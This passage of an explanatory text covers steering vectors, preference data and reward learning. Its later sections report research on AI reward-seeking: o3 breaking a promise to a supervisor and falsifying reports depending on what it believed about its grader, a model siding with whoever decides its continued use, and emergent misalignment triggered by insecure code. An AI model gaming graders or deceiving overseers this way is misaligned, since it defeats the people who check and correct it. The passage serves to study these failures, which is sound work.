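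Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked whether writing the examples differently would help. They took 36 datasets of the same kind and made vectors from seven types of prompt. Some prompts included the answer, some added an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and some added five worked examples. They made each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others.

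All seven types moved the answers in the right direction on average, and none was clearly the best. The answers to about a third of the test questions moved the wrong way, and this share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across the datasets. The study used only Llama 2, so it largely confirms the earlier finding and doesn't show how often newer models fail.

How closely the differences within pairs agreed in direction was a better predictor of success. For example, a dataset with the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) and a dataset with (1, 3) and (1, −3) both average to (1, 0), so they produce the same vector. Each difference in the first dataset points almost exactly along that vector, with a cosine of 0.995, but in the second the cosine is only 0.32, and the vector describes neither pair well. In the real datasets, greater agreement was associated with larger effects and fewer questions where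 steering had the opposite of the intended effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Braun (2025), extends this work on the same model and concludes that steering fails when a single direction is too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

A developer can measure this agreement before steering anything, and drop a behaviour that seems unlikely to steer well. But high agreement doesn't show that the vector captures the right goal. If every polite example is longer than its partner by the same amount, every difference is (1, 0.8) and the agreement is perfect.

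Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the wanted and unwanted activations formed clearly separate groups along the vector. Bas and Novak found no such relationship across their 50 behaviours, with a correlation of −0.045. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Bas and Novak measured the size of the gap between the groups, while Braun and colleagues measured it relative to the spread within each group. Even with a wide gap, the groups can overlap if they are scattered enough.

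### How many examples a vector needs

Random differences between examples tend to cancel out in an average. Their effect shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so quadrupling the pairs halves it. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 randomly chosen examples varied widely from one draw to the next. With 200 to 500 examples, the vectors were nearly identical across draws, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

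Other studies point to similar numbers. *VSPO* (2026), which uses steering vectors to help train a model, found that the quality of a vector for expertise rose quickly over the first 100 to 150 pairs and then levelled off. Bas and Novak report that vectors made from more examples could be multiplied by larger factors before the answers degraded, but they show this only for a vegan persona.

A few hundred pairs therefore seem enough to produce a stable vector, at least for behaviours like these, but they don't ensure that it is the right one. The vector for politeness plus length would be just as stable, because adding pairs reduces only the random part of the error.

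At the other extreme, a developer can make a vector from a single example by adjusting its numbers until the model gives a chosen output. An activation has thousands of numbers, so many vectors could produce that output, and they may affect the model's responses to other prompts differently. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports that a vector optimised on a single example made harmful output more likely in response to unrelated open-ended questions. Fine-tuning on insecure code can also spread harmful behaviour to other subjects. The example was compatible with both a narrow goal and a much broader one, and nothing in the optimisation favoured the narrow one.

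### Taking examples from the model's own training

The source of the examples can matter too. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) suggest taking them from the model's own fine-tuning data, since those data shaped the behaviour. They tested the idea on refusal with the 8-billion-weight versions of Tülu 3, whose fine-tuning data are public, and Llama 3.1 Instruct, whose data are not. They built each vector from 128 examples of a model refusing and 128 of a model complying.

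The researchers subtracted the vector on harmful requests to see whether the model would comply, and added it on harmless ones to see whether it would refuse. A request counted as a success if at least one of the strengths they tried had the intended effect and left the answer readable. The score is the average of the success rates on harmful and harmless requests.

| Source of the examples | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Score on Tülu | Score on Llama |
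|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| CoCoNot | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| CoCoNot, part left out of the fine-tuning data | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

On Tülu, the three datasets from its own training scored 0.066 higher on average than the other four. The advantage was larger on Llama, at 0.090, although Llama is not known to have trained on any of the seven. If the three did better because Tülu had learned from them, the advantage should have been smaller on Llama. The part of CoCoNot that Tülu never trained on also did as well as the part it did. Do-Not-Answer accounts for much of the gap, and without it the advantage on Tülu drops to 0.012. These results support choosing examples for their quality more than for their familiarity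 to the model.

The scoring is also generous, because a vector gets credit for a request if it works at any strength. A developer has to pick a strength in advance, and one that suits some requests may be too weak or too strong for others.

Few developers publish their training data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model was trained on, for instance from the probability it assigned to the text. On Tülu, vectors made from the 128 most probable examples of each kind scored 0.009 to 0.014 higher than vectors made from random selections, which is small enough to be chance. On Llama, they scored 0.058 to 0.454 lower. Trying to pick out training examples from a pool that may contain none can evidently make the vector much worse.

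### Different vectors that pass the same test

Braun and colleagues tried seven types of prompt for producing steering vectors. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that this is unavoidable, because no one can identify a single correct vector from a model's behaviour.

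For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is roughly λJv, where J is a table showing how strongly each output score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose that some direction z has no effect on the output, so Jz = 0. Then

J(v + z) = Jv + Jz = Jv

If the model ignores a direction z, adding any multiple of z to a steering vector v doesn't change its effect, so infinitely many vectors fit the same behaviour. For instance, if an activation has three numbers and the model ignores the third, the vectors (1, 0.8, 0) and (1, 0.8, 5) produce the same output.

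The algebra is correct, but the proof assumes that some directions have no effect on the model's output. The tested models have activations of 2,048 or 4,096 numbers and tens of thousands of output scores, so in principle every direction could affect at least one score. J also changes with the prompt, so the same direction must have no effect on the output for any of the prompts in question.

As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath ran 200 prompts through Llama 3.1 and found that its activations varied noticeably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. If each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 199 directions, however the model works. Pushing activations in a direction where they didn't vary may also have a strong effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation are the ones that have little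 effect on the model's output.

Their main experiment covered five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each one, they made a vector from 50 pairs and steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B with it. They then added a random direction at right angles to the vector, steered again, and had other models score how strongly the answers showed the trait. The scores for the two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. By convention, a difference under 0.2 is negligible.

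The added direction hardly changed the trait scores, but it did affect the model's output. The paper also measures how far each vector moves the model's raw output scores. On Qwen, a random direction of the same length as the steering vector moved these scores 85 to 105 percent as far as the steering vector did. On Llama, the figure was 54 to 84 percent.

Venkatesh and Kurapath report that adding the direction changed the output scores 27 to 53 percent less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of the same length. But replacing the vector moves the activation further, since it removes one vector and adds another. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to the one it replaces, so the activation moves about √2 times as far. Even if the model were equally sensitive to every direction, adding would have about 0.71 times the effect of replacing.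 The measured ratios on Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73, consistent with equal sensitivity. On Llama, they were 0.47 to 0.68, so there may be a modest effect there.

Another problem is that two vectors will produce equally polite answers if neither changes politeness, so the results need to be compared with those from no steering. The paper says that its vectors reliably shifted the traits, but it shows the trait scores without steering only as points on a graph, with no numbers. The changes in raw output scores prove that the vectors affected the model, but not that they changed the trait. In one case, two vectors for sentiment on Llama had a cosine of −0.54, so they pointed partly in opposite directions, yet the sentiment of the answers differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could mean that very different vectors can have the same effect, or that neither had much effect on sentiment.

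In another test, the equivalence failed for truthfulness and agreeableness, where the answers differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. The researchers attribute this to unreliable scoring of abstract traits, but more scatter in the scores would normally make the figure smaller, because it is the difference divided by the scatter.

A direction that has no effect on any prompt is harmless. A developer who ends up with (1, 0.8, 5) instead of (1, 0.8, 0) gets a model that behaves the same way, and the ambiguity matters only to someone who wants to read the vector as the model's representation of politeness. The danger comes from directions that have no effect on the test prompts but do affect other prompts. Suppose the firm makes a vector for warmth and tests it on routine questions about bills. One version adds only warmth, and another also makes the chatbot give in to demands. Both may score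 the same on the routine questions but produce different replies when a customer insists on a refund they aren't owed. That customer's message is a discriminating example, and the firm has to include one like it in the test to see the difference.

Safety research has found vectors that differ in this way. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that steering can weaken a model's defences against harmful requests, and that much of this damage comes from a single direction within the vector. Removing that direction preserved the intended effect and largely restored the defences, including against kinds of attack that the researchers had not used to find it. Both the original and the corrected vector would therefore have passed a test of the intended behaviour alone.

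*OPIUM* describes how steering vectors that make a model more useful can weaken its safety, while vectors that strengthen refusal can make it reject harmless requests. Its method computes a new vector from two sets of prompts. The new vector has to keep the original's effect on the first set and match safer behavior on the second, where the original fails. Somebody must first find the prompts on which the original fails.

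## Preference data: what comparisons can and cannot convey

Developers make a steering vector from examples they have sorted into wanted and unwanted. A preference pair only ranks one response above another, but developers train reward models on these pairs and use those models to shape much of a chatbot's behaviour.

### From choices to scores

In the Bradley–Terry model described earlier, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

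a − b = log (chance of preferring the first / chance of preferring the second)

Suppose a customer asks the firm about a duplicate charge, and people judge pairs drawn from three possible replies. Reply A only apologises, B explains how to dispute the charge, and C explains this and offers to check the account. B beats A in 88 of 100 comparisons, so the gap between their scores is log(88/12), or about 2. C beats B in 73 of 100, a gap of about 1. If A scores 0, then B scores 2 and C scores 3. The model predicts that C would beat A about 95 percent of the time, although nobody has compared them.

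The same pair seldom appears twice in real data, so a neural network computes the scores from the text. The training loss for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the recorded choice. If the two scores differ by 2, the loss is 0.13 when the person picked the higher-scored option and 2.13 when they picked the other, so surprising choices change the network most.

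The chatbot then trains to maximise

average reward − β × divergence from the original model

The divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from where they started, and β sets how much that costs. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, restate the known solution to this problem:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

For the three replies, it gives:

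| Reply | Score | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: apologises | 0 | 60% | 12% | 1% |
| B: explains | 2 | 30% | 46% | 29% |
| C: explains and offers to check | 3 | 10% | 42% | 70% |

The original model has much the same role here as the original query in Rocchio's formula. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of the original model's log-probability and the reward, and a smaller β gives the examples more weight.

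### Better and worse responses as two groups

Bradley–Terry assumes that every response has a hidden score. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, started from the data instead and asked what the training recovers. Their main result follows in a few lines:

1. For a given prompt, suppose the better responses come from one distribution, p₊, and the worse ones from another, p₋, and that each draw is independent of the other.
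2. The chance of drawing y as the better response and z as the worse one is p₊(y) × p₋(z). The chance of the reverse is p₊(z) × p₋(y).
3. If the pair consists of y and z, the odds that y is the better one are therefore p₊(y)/p₋(y) divided by p₊(z)/p₋(z).
4. The logarithm of these odds is a difference between two numbers, one for each response, which is the form that Bradley–Terry requires.

The learned score is therefore

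score(y) = log [p₊(y) / p₋(y)]

apart from a constant. This has the same form as the log likelihood ratio behind a search engine's relevance weights, with better responses in place of relevant documents and worse responses in place of non-relevant ones.

The parallel extends to single features if they occur independently within each group. A feature found in a share p of better responses and a share u of worse ones adds its relevance weight, log [p(1 − u) / (u(1 − p))], to the score. If 80 percent of the better responses explain how to dispute a charge and 40 percent of the worse ones do, an explanation adds 1.79. If 70 percent of the better responses are long and 30 percent of the worse ones are, length adds 1.69. But if the better responses are long only because explanations take up space, adding the two weights counts the same evidence twice. A reward model can separate the effects of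 length and explanation if the data include long responses without explanations and short responses with them.

A search engine compares relevant documents with a whole collection, nearly all of it unrelated to the query, whereas a reward model compares winning answers with losing answers to the same prompt, often written by the same chatbot. Whatever the winning and losing answers share gets no weight, just as "jaguar" got none when the software compared only pages that contained the word.

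Independence fails if, for example, someone writes the better response by editing the worse one. The score may then no longer be a log ratio of densities, and there may be no set of scores that fits the choices. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70 percent of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score and predicts a 50-50 split for each pair.

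Pukdee and colleagues proved that training finds the closest fit of this kind, giving more weight to pairs that people compare more often. They tested this on artificial data. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted chances were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula and 6.6 when the data was designed to violate it. The scores approached the same target in both cases, so someone who looked only at the scores wouldn't see the problem.

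Edited pairs can still be useful. If the firm adds an explanation to a reply and changes nothing else, comparing the two versions isolates the value of the explanation. But the developer can't assume that the usual formula describes such data well.

### Large gaps and linked comparisons

Pukdee and colleagues identify two things that make scores easier to learn. One is the *margin*, the gap between the true scores of two responses. A model whose estimate is off by 0.3 still ranks the pair correctly if the true gap is 1, but it can reverse the order if the gap is 0.1.

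The other is *connectivity*, or how well the comparisons link the responses together. Suppose people compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D doesn't change the predictions for the pairs people saw, but it can reverse the ranking of A and C. A single comparison between the groups links them, but only weakly. A neural network can also connect responses that share features, so the researchers' measure depends on the kinds of scores the network can learn and the responses it will face later.

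In their artificial data, connectivity was low when the worse responses were nearly always very bad or nearly always very good. Low connectivity went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. The researchers also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a set of general requests to chatbots:

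| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP, from Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but did better than the two datasets that focus on safety, perhaps because its comparisons were closer to those in the test. But four datasets are little evidence for a general rule. PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. The correct answers in the test came from another reward model.

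### What unlimited comparisons leave open

Some ambiguity would remain even if the firm could collect unlimited comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out, for different kinds of data, which reward functions fit equally well. They count the ambiguity as harmless if all those functions lead to the same result in use.

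Adding a constant to every score for a prompt is usually harmless. Since people compare responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to every score for one prompt and 50 to every score for another doesn't change the model's predictions. The constants also cancel when the chatbot's probabilities for a prompt are scaled to add up to one. But the firm couldn't rely on a fixed cutoff, such as having a human check every reply that scores below 2, because the same score can mean different things for different prompts.

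Comparisons may also fail to show how much better one response is than another. If people always choose the response with the higher score, their choices reveal only the order. Scores of 0, 1 and 3 for responses A, B and C fit those choices as well as scores of 0, 2 and 3. Suppose one version of the chatbot always gives B, while another gives A or C with equal probability. The second version averages 1.5, which is better than B if B scores 1 and worse if B scores 2.

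A single comparison shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues show that inconsistent choices can reveal the strength of a preference if people make mistakes exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, because the size of the gap between two options then determines how often each is chosen. That is a strong assumption. B may beat A 88 percent of the time because everyone wavers slightly, or because 88 percent of people always prefer B and the rest always prefer A.

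When each example is a sequence of steps, such as a robot's movements, comparing only complete runs doesn't show which step earned the reward, because moving reward between steps can change every run's total by the same amount and leave the comparisons unchanged. In an idealised setting, comparing fragments of any length removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't determine the reward for anything that couldn't happen in training. If the robot's surroundings change and such an event becomes possible, its score depends on the biases of the learning method.

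They proved a stronger result for some kinds of demonstration. If the reward depends on an action's outcome, a reward function can fit all the data from one environment and still give any average reward to actions whose outcomes differ in a new environment. They suggest combining data from several environments, because most sources of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment.

Comparisons also can't show how much a feature matters if it never varies within a pair. Suppose a reply's score is 2 × explanation + w × honesty, and both replies in every pair are honest. Honesty then cancels out of the difference between their scores, so w could be 5, 0 or −5 and the model would fit the choices equally well. More pairs of this kind wouldn't help, so the firm needs pairs in which one reply is honest and the other isn't.

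Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose letting people mark two options as incomparable. A cautious driver and a fast one, for example, may each be better on a different objective. Such answers are usually discarded, which loses evidence that the objectives conflict. Their method learns a separate score for each objective, but this makes training harder. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex, and they prove that no model meeting their basic requirements has a convex loss. The comparisons also leave more than an added constant undetermined in the scores.

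### Reading what is in the pairs

A developer can check which features vary before paying anyone to compare responses. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, call the features that differ within pairs a dataset's *measurable* preferences, and the features that predict people's choices its *expressed* preferences. Their method finds both without a list of features prepared in advance:

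1. Convert each response to a vector and subtract one vector in each pair from the other.
2. Train a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rebuilds each difference from a few reusable features. It learns 32 features per dataset and uses about four for each pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe the feature in words. Keep the description only if it matches the feature on other pairs.
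4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The first three steps don't use people's choices. The researchers applied the method to seven public datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the features predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a trained reward model. The features therefore capture much, but not all, of what a reward model can learn. In one dataset, people had explained their choices, and 60 percent of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent when the researchers picked inactive features at random.

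The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets both instructed people to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they answered at all. Community Alignment had one model write four answers with different values, so these differed more in content. PRISM therefore gave people fewer chances to show that they cared about the content of an answer.

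The next table gives some of the expressed preferences. The last column is the change in a response's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
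| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

These are correlations, and the sustainability result shows how they can mislead. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmental concerns is unlikely to explain the result, since three quarters of the annotators in Community Alignment described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability everywhere, including in answers to people who want to know about it.

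Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. Developers often mix such datasets, so opposite preferences may cancel out.

On LMArena, where people vote on answers to their own prompts, votes against refusals often favoured unsafe content. To test a correction, Movva and colleagues took the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them, and trained a small reward model on the edited data. The swaps raised the model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. They didn't significantly change its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions.

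Someone who asks for harmful content presumably wants it, so most of those votes were probably not mistakes and may convey the voters' goal quite well. The relabelling replaced that goal with the developer's, which was a decision the developer had to make.

### Correcting what the data would teach

Bhalla and colleagues tested whether features in the pairs predict what a model will learn. They compared the preferred and rejected responses in Dolci, an open preference dataset, and then trained Llama 3.1 8B directly on it, without a separate reward model. Features that were more common in the preferred responses generally became more common in the trained model's answers. The predictions accounted for 90 percent of the variation in how much each group of features changed.

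The predictions were less accurate, at 58 percent, for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt, some of which made up only about 0.1 percent of the data. The test also used prompts from Dolci, so predictions for other prompts could be worse. Still, the analysis found that Dolci contained examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the chatbot scored lower on safety after training than before.

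The researchers describe four ways to keep a model from learning an unwanted feature:

- remove examples, or parts of them, that contain the feature;
- subtract a score for the feature from the reward;
- add a steering vector for the feature during training;
- add an instruction that asks for the feature during training, and leave it out afterwards.

The last two methods work, though they seem backwards, because the vector or instruction already produces the feature, so training does less to build it into the model's weights. To test all four methods, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence and talk of goblins in the data for 5 percent of prompts. All the methods reduced the traits, though removing individual words worked less well for broad traits such as overconfidence, which aren't tied to particular words.

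People can also correct the inferences drawn from their own choices. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes, but an ordinary preference model could also attribute the choice to alphabetical order. In the paper's method, a language model suggests reasons for many choices and condenses them into a short list, such as humour and suspense for films. The software then learns how much each person cares about each item.

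The researchers tested this with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Everyone made 20 choices. Some people also saw three of the model's inferences after each choice and could remove them or change their strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent". The table shows the gain in accuracy on choices held back from training, in percentage points.

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
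|---|---|---|
| Learning from ten named features instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Also letting people keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also letting people change their strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The named features gave the largest gain and needed no extra work from the person. Corrections helped most after only a few choices, when the person's preferences were still most uncertain. The drop of 0.7 points for films could be due to chance, but people in that group clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections. People's agreement with a description of their preferences is therefore not good evidence that the description predicts their choices. People could correct only the features on the list, so a film fan who cares about the music could not add it if the list left it out.

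### Optimising a learned reward too far

Gaps in the data become more dangerous once a chatbot trains on the reward, because training pushes it toward whatever replies score highest. Suppose the chatbot in the earlier example rarely gives a fourth reply, D, which promises a refund the firm doesn't owe. No pair in the data contained a false promise, and the reward model scores D at 6 because it sounds helpful, while the firm would score it at −6. The table shows what happens as β falls and the reward counts for more, if C starts at 9.9 percent of replies and D at 0.1 percent.

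| | Share of reply D | Average learned score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| β = 2 | 1.1% | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| β = 1 | 7.7% | 2.46 | 1.53 |
| β = 0.5 | 74.1% | 5.14 | −3.75 |

When a system is optimised against a learned score, that score can keep rising while the true score rises at first and then collapses. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI found this pattern in experiments where a large reward model stood in for human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised language models against those smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising after the large model's scores had begun to fall.

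This resembles query drift, in which each revision makes the results look better by the software's own measure. The penalty limits the damage much as anchoring to the original query does. But in query drift the query changes every round, while here the reward model stays the same and the chatbot's answers shift toward ones the reward model scores incorrectly. Search software can also return only existing documents, whereas a chatbot can write new text, so training can trigger errors in the reward model that no existing text would.

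Training can go wrong even when β isn't low, and raising β isn't a cure because it also holds back real improvements. A better remedy is to have people compare the new answers and update the reward model. Christiano and colleagues did this throughout training in their 2017 experiments. When they instead used only comparisons gathered at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. In the firm's case, a single comparison between C and D could expose the false promise, provided the person comparing them knows that the firm doesn't owe the refund.

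### When a model judges its own answers

Instead of asking people to compare responses, developers can use a language model, sometimes the same one they are training. This is closer to pseudo-relevance feedback, because the labels come from the system's current guess.

Suppose the model chooses the longer of two equally good replies 60 percent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of log 1.5. With β = 0.5, one round of training multiplies the odds of a long reply by 1.5², or 2.25. If half the replies are long at first, the share of long replies rises to 69 percent after one round. If each new round starts from the latest model and measures the penalty from there, the share reaches 84 percent after two rounds and 92 percent after three, even though the bias in judging stays the same. If every round measures the penalty from the original model, the share stays at 69 percent. Anchoring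 had the same effect in the jaguar example.

Collecting more judgements doesn't correct this bias, because they repeat the same preference. Using a second model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't share the bias.

Judging an answer stops resembling unchecked search feedback when the judge uses information that the first answer didn't reflect. Software that treats its top ten results as relevant adds no new evidence about them. A model that rereads its answer may detect an error it made while writing, just as Llama improved search feedback by rejecting some of the top results. Some tasks also allow an outside check, such as running a program. For the firm's chatbot, the only such check on whether a customer left satisfied is to ask the customer.

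### Pleasing the user or pleasing the grader

A chatbot that gets high scores may have learned to do what users want, or just what is rewarded by the grader (the process that scores its answers). Both goals fit every example in which the grader rewards what users want.

Developers can normally separate two goals by adding an example on which they conflict. This doesn't work in the usual way when one goal is to do what the developer wants and the other is to score well with the grader. If the developer finds a case where the grader is wrong and corrects the score, the two goals agree on that case again, so a model with either goal can fit the new example.

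Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found a way around this by changing what a model believes about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, call the tendency to act on such beliefs *reward-seeking*. They first used a harmless choice in programming, between two ways of building a list, a "comprehension" and a loop:

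1. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and manuals, in which the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

The difference between the two rates is the *grader gap*. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's, because a model that learned only that the grader likes comprehensions might assume that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake.

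Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They varied three features of programming style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less.

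The next experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who demand honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
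|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy could therefore look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern. The documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader and the leadership at the same time, so the results show that its beliefs about the grader had more effect than its beliefs about the leadership's wishes, which may still have had some effect.

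To check the method, the researchers trained each of three models to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority for all three. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. The researchers think its training hadn't fully worked, which is plausible but means the test may miss a weak preference. They also tested a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

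The rise during o3's training was clear on the short programming tasks and the promise task but mixed on two other sets, possibly because the models recalled the invented documents less often there. The rise might simply have come from later copies learning the documents better. The small gaps between the other authorities don't rule this out, since a model that gave them equal weight would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. The researchers examined this explanation and several others separately, and concluded that none accounted for the rise.

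Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to wanting a high reward are about as plausible. For example, a model that wanted developers to keep using it would also have a reason to give answers that score well. A test in which the grader and the user want different things might not detect such a model, because it could side with whichever of them it expected to decide whether it stayed in use.

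## What written rules and reasons add to examples

Højmark and colleagues changed o3's behavior by training it on invented documents about what its grader would reward. Developers can similarly train a model on documents that explain the examples they give it. Researchers measure what the explanation adds by keeping the examples the same and changing only the accompanying text.

### One set of cheeses, two explanations

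In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. The examples are ambiguous because every one of them fits a preference for affordable things, for American things, or for just these cheeses.

Li and colleagues, who work at Anthropic and in its fellows programme, trained each copy on a different set of machine-written documents about its model spec before fine-tuning it on the cheese preferences. One spec explained the preferences by a liking for affordable, easy-to-get things, and the other by a liking for American culture. They call this step *model spec midtraining* because it comes between a model's general training on text and its fine-tuning.

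Both copies then learned from the same cheese examples. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies that learned from the documents but not the cheese examples showed these values less.

In terms of the number game, the documents changed the prior. More cheeses would fit both goals equally well, so if the documents make affordability 20 times as plausible as patriotism, it will still be 20 times as plausible after a thousand cheeses. The examples still count against the possibility that the model has no such preference.

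### Insecure code for a class

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming, for example by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. On eight selected questions, it misbehaved in about 20 percent of its answers, while the original model never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

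The experiment also had two controls. One kept the requests and replaced the flawed code with secure code. The other kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither control produced broad misbehaviour, even though the model in the second learned to write the same code as before. Hidden flaws that nobody asked for fit the goal "harm the user". When a teacher asks for the flaws, writing them also fits the goal "do what the user asks", which the model was already inclined to do.

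The classroom requests did not completely rule out the bad goal. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and again saw almost no misbehaviour on the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to resemble the training requests, adding a line about preparing materials for a class and a note that the purpose was legitimate, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code gave almost no such answers with either wording. The effect varies by model, and GPT-4o hardly showed it, at 0.3 percent. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned something like "behave badly when the message resembles the training requests", which also fits the training examples. The standard questions didn't reveal this because they lacked the classroom wording.

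### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In the classroom examples, the flawed code was there because the user had asked for it. *Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea to any unwanted behaviour. The developer adds an instruction to produce that behaviour to the training prompts, and later removes the instruction. This is one of the four corrections that Bhalla and colleagues tested on preference data.

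Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, show how it works with a perfect confound. They took English maths questions and rewrote every answer in Spanish, in capital letters. The examples don't show whether the goal is Spanish, capitals or both. They then fine-tuned copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with different instructions in the training prompts. The table shows how the copies answered after training, when the prompt asked only for a helpful and concise assistant.

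| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always speak in capitals | 0% | 96% |

A model trained on Spanish answers written in capitals learned both habits when training included no special instruction. When the training instruction asked for Spanish, the model mostly learned only the capitals, although no training example contained English in capitals. One sentence of instruction was enough to separate two features that always appeared together in the examples. But the result depended on the later prompt, and when that prompt did not ask for concise answers, the share of English answers in capitals fell from 75 to 35 percent.

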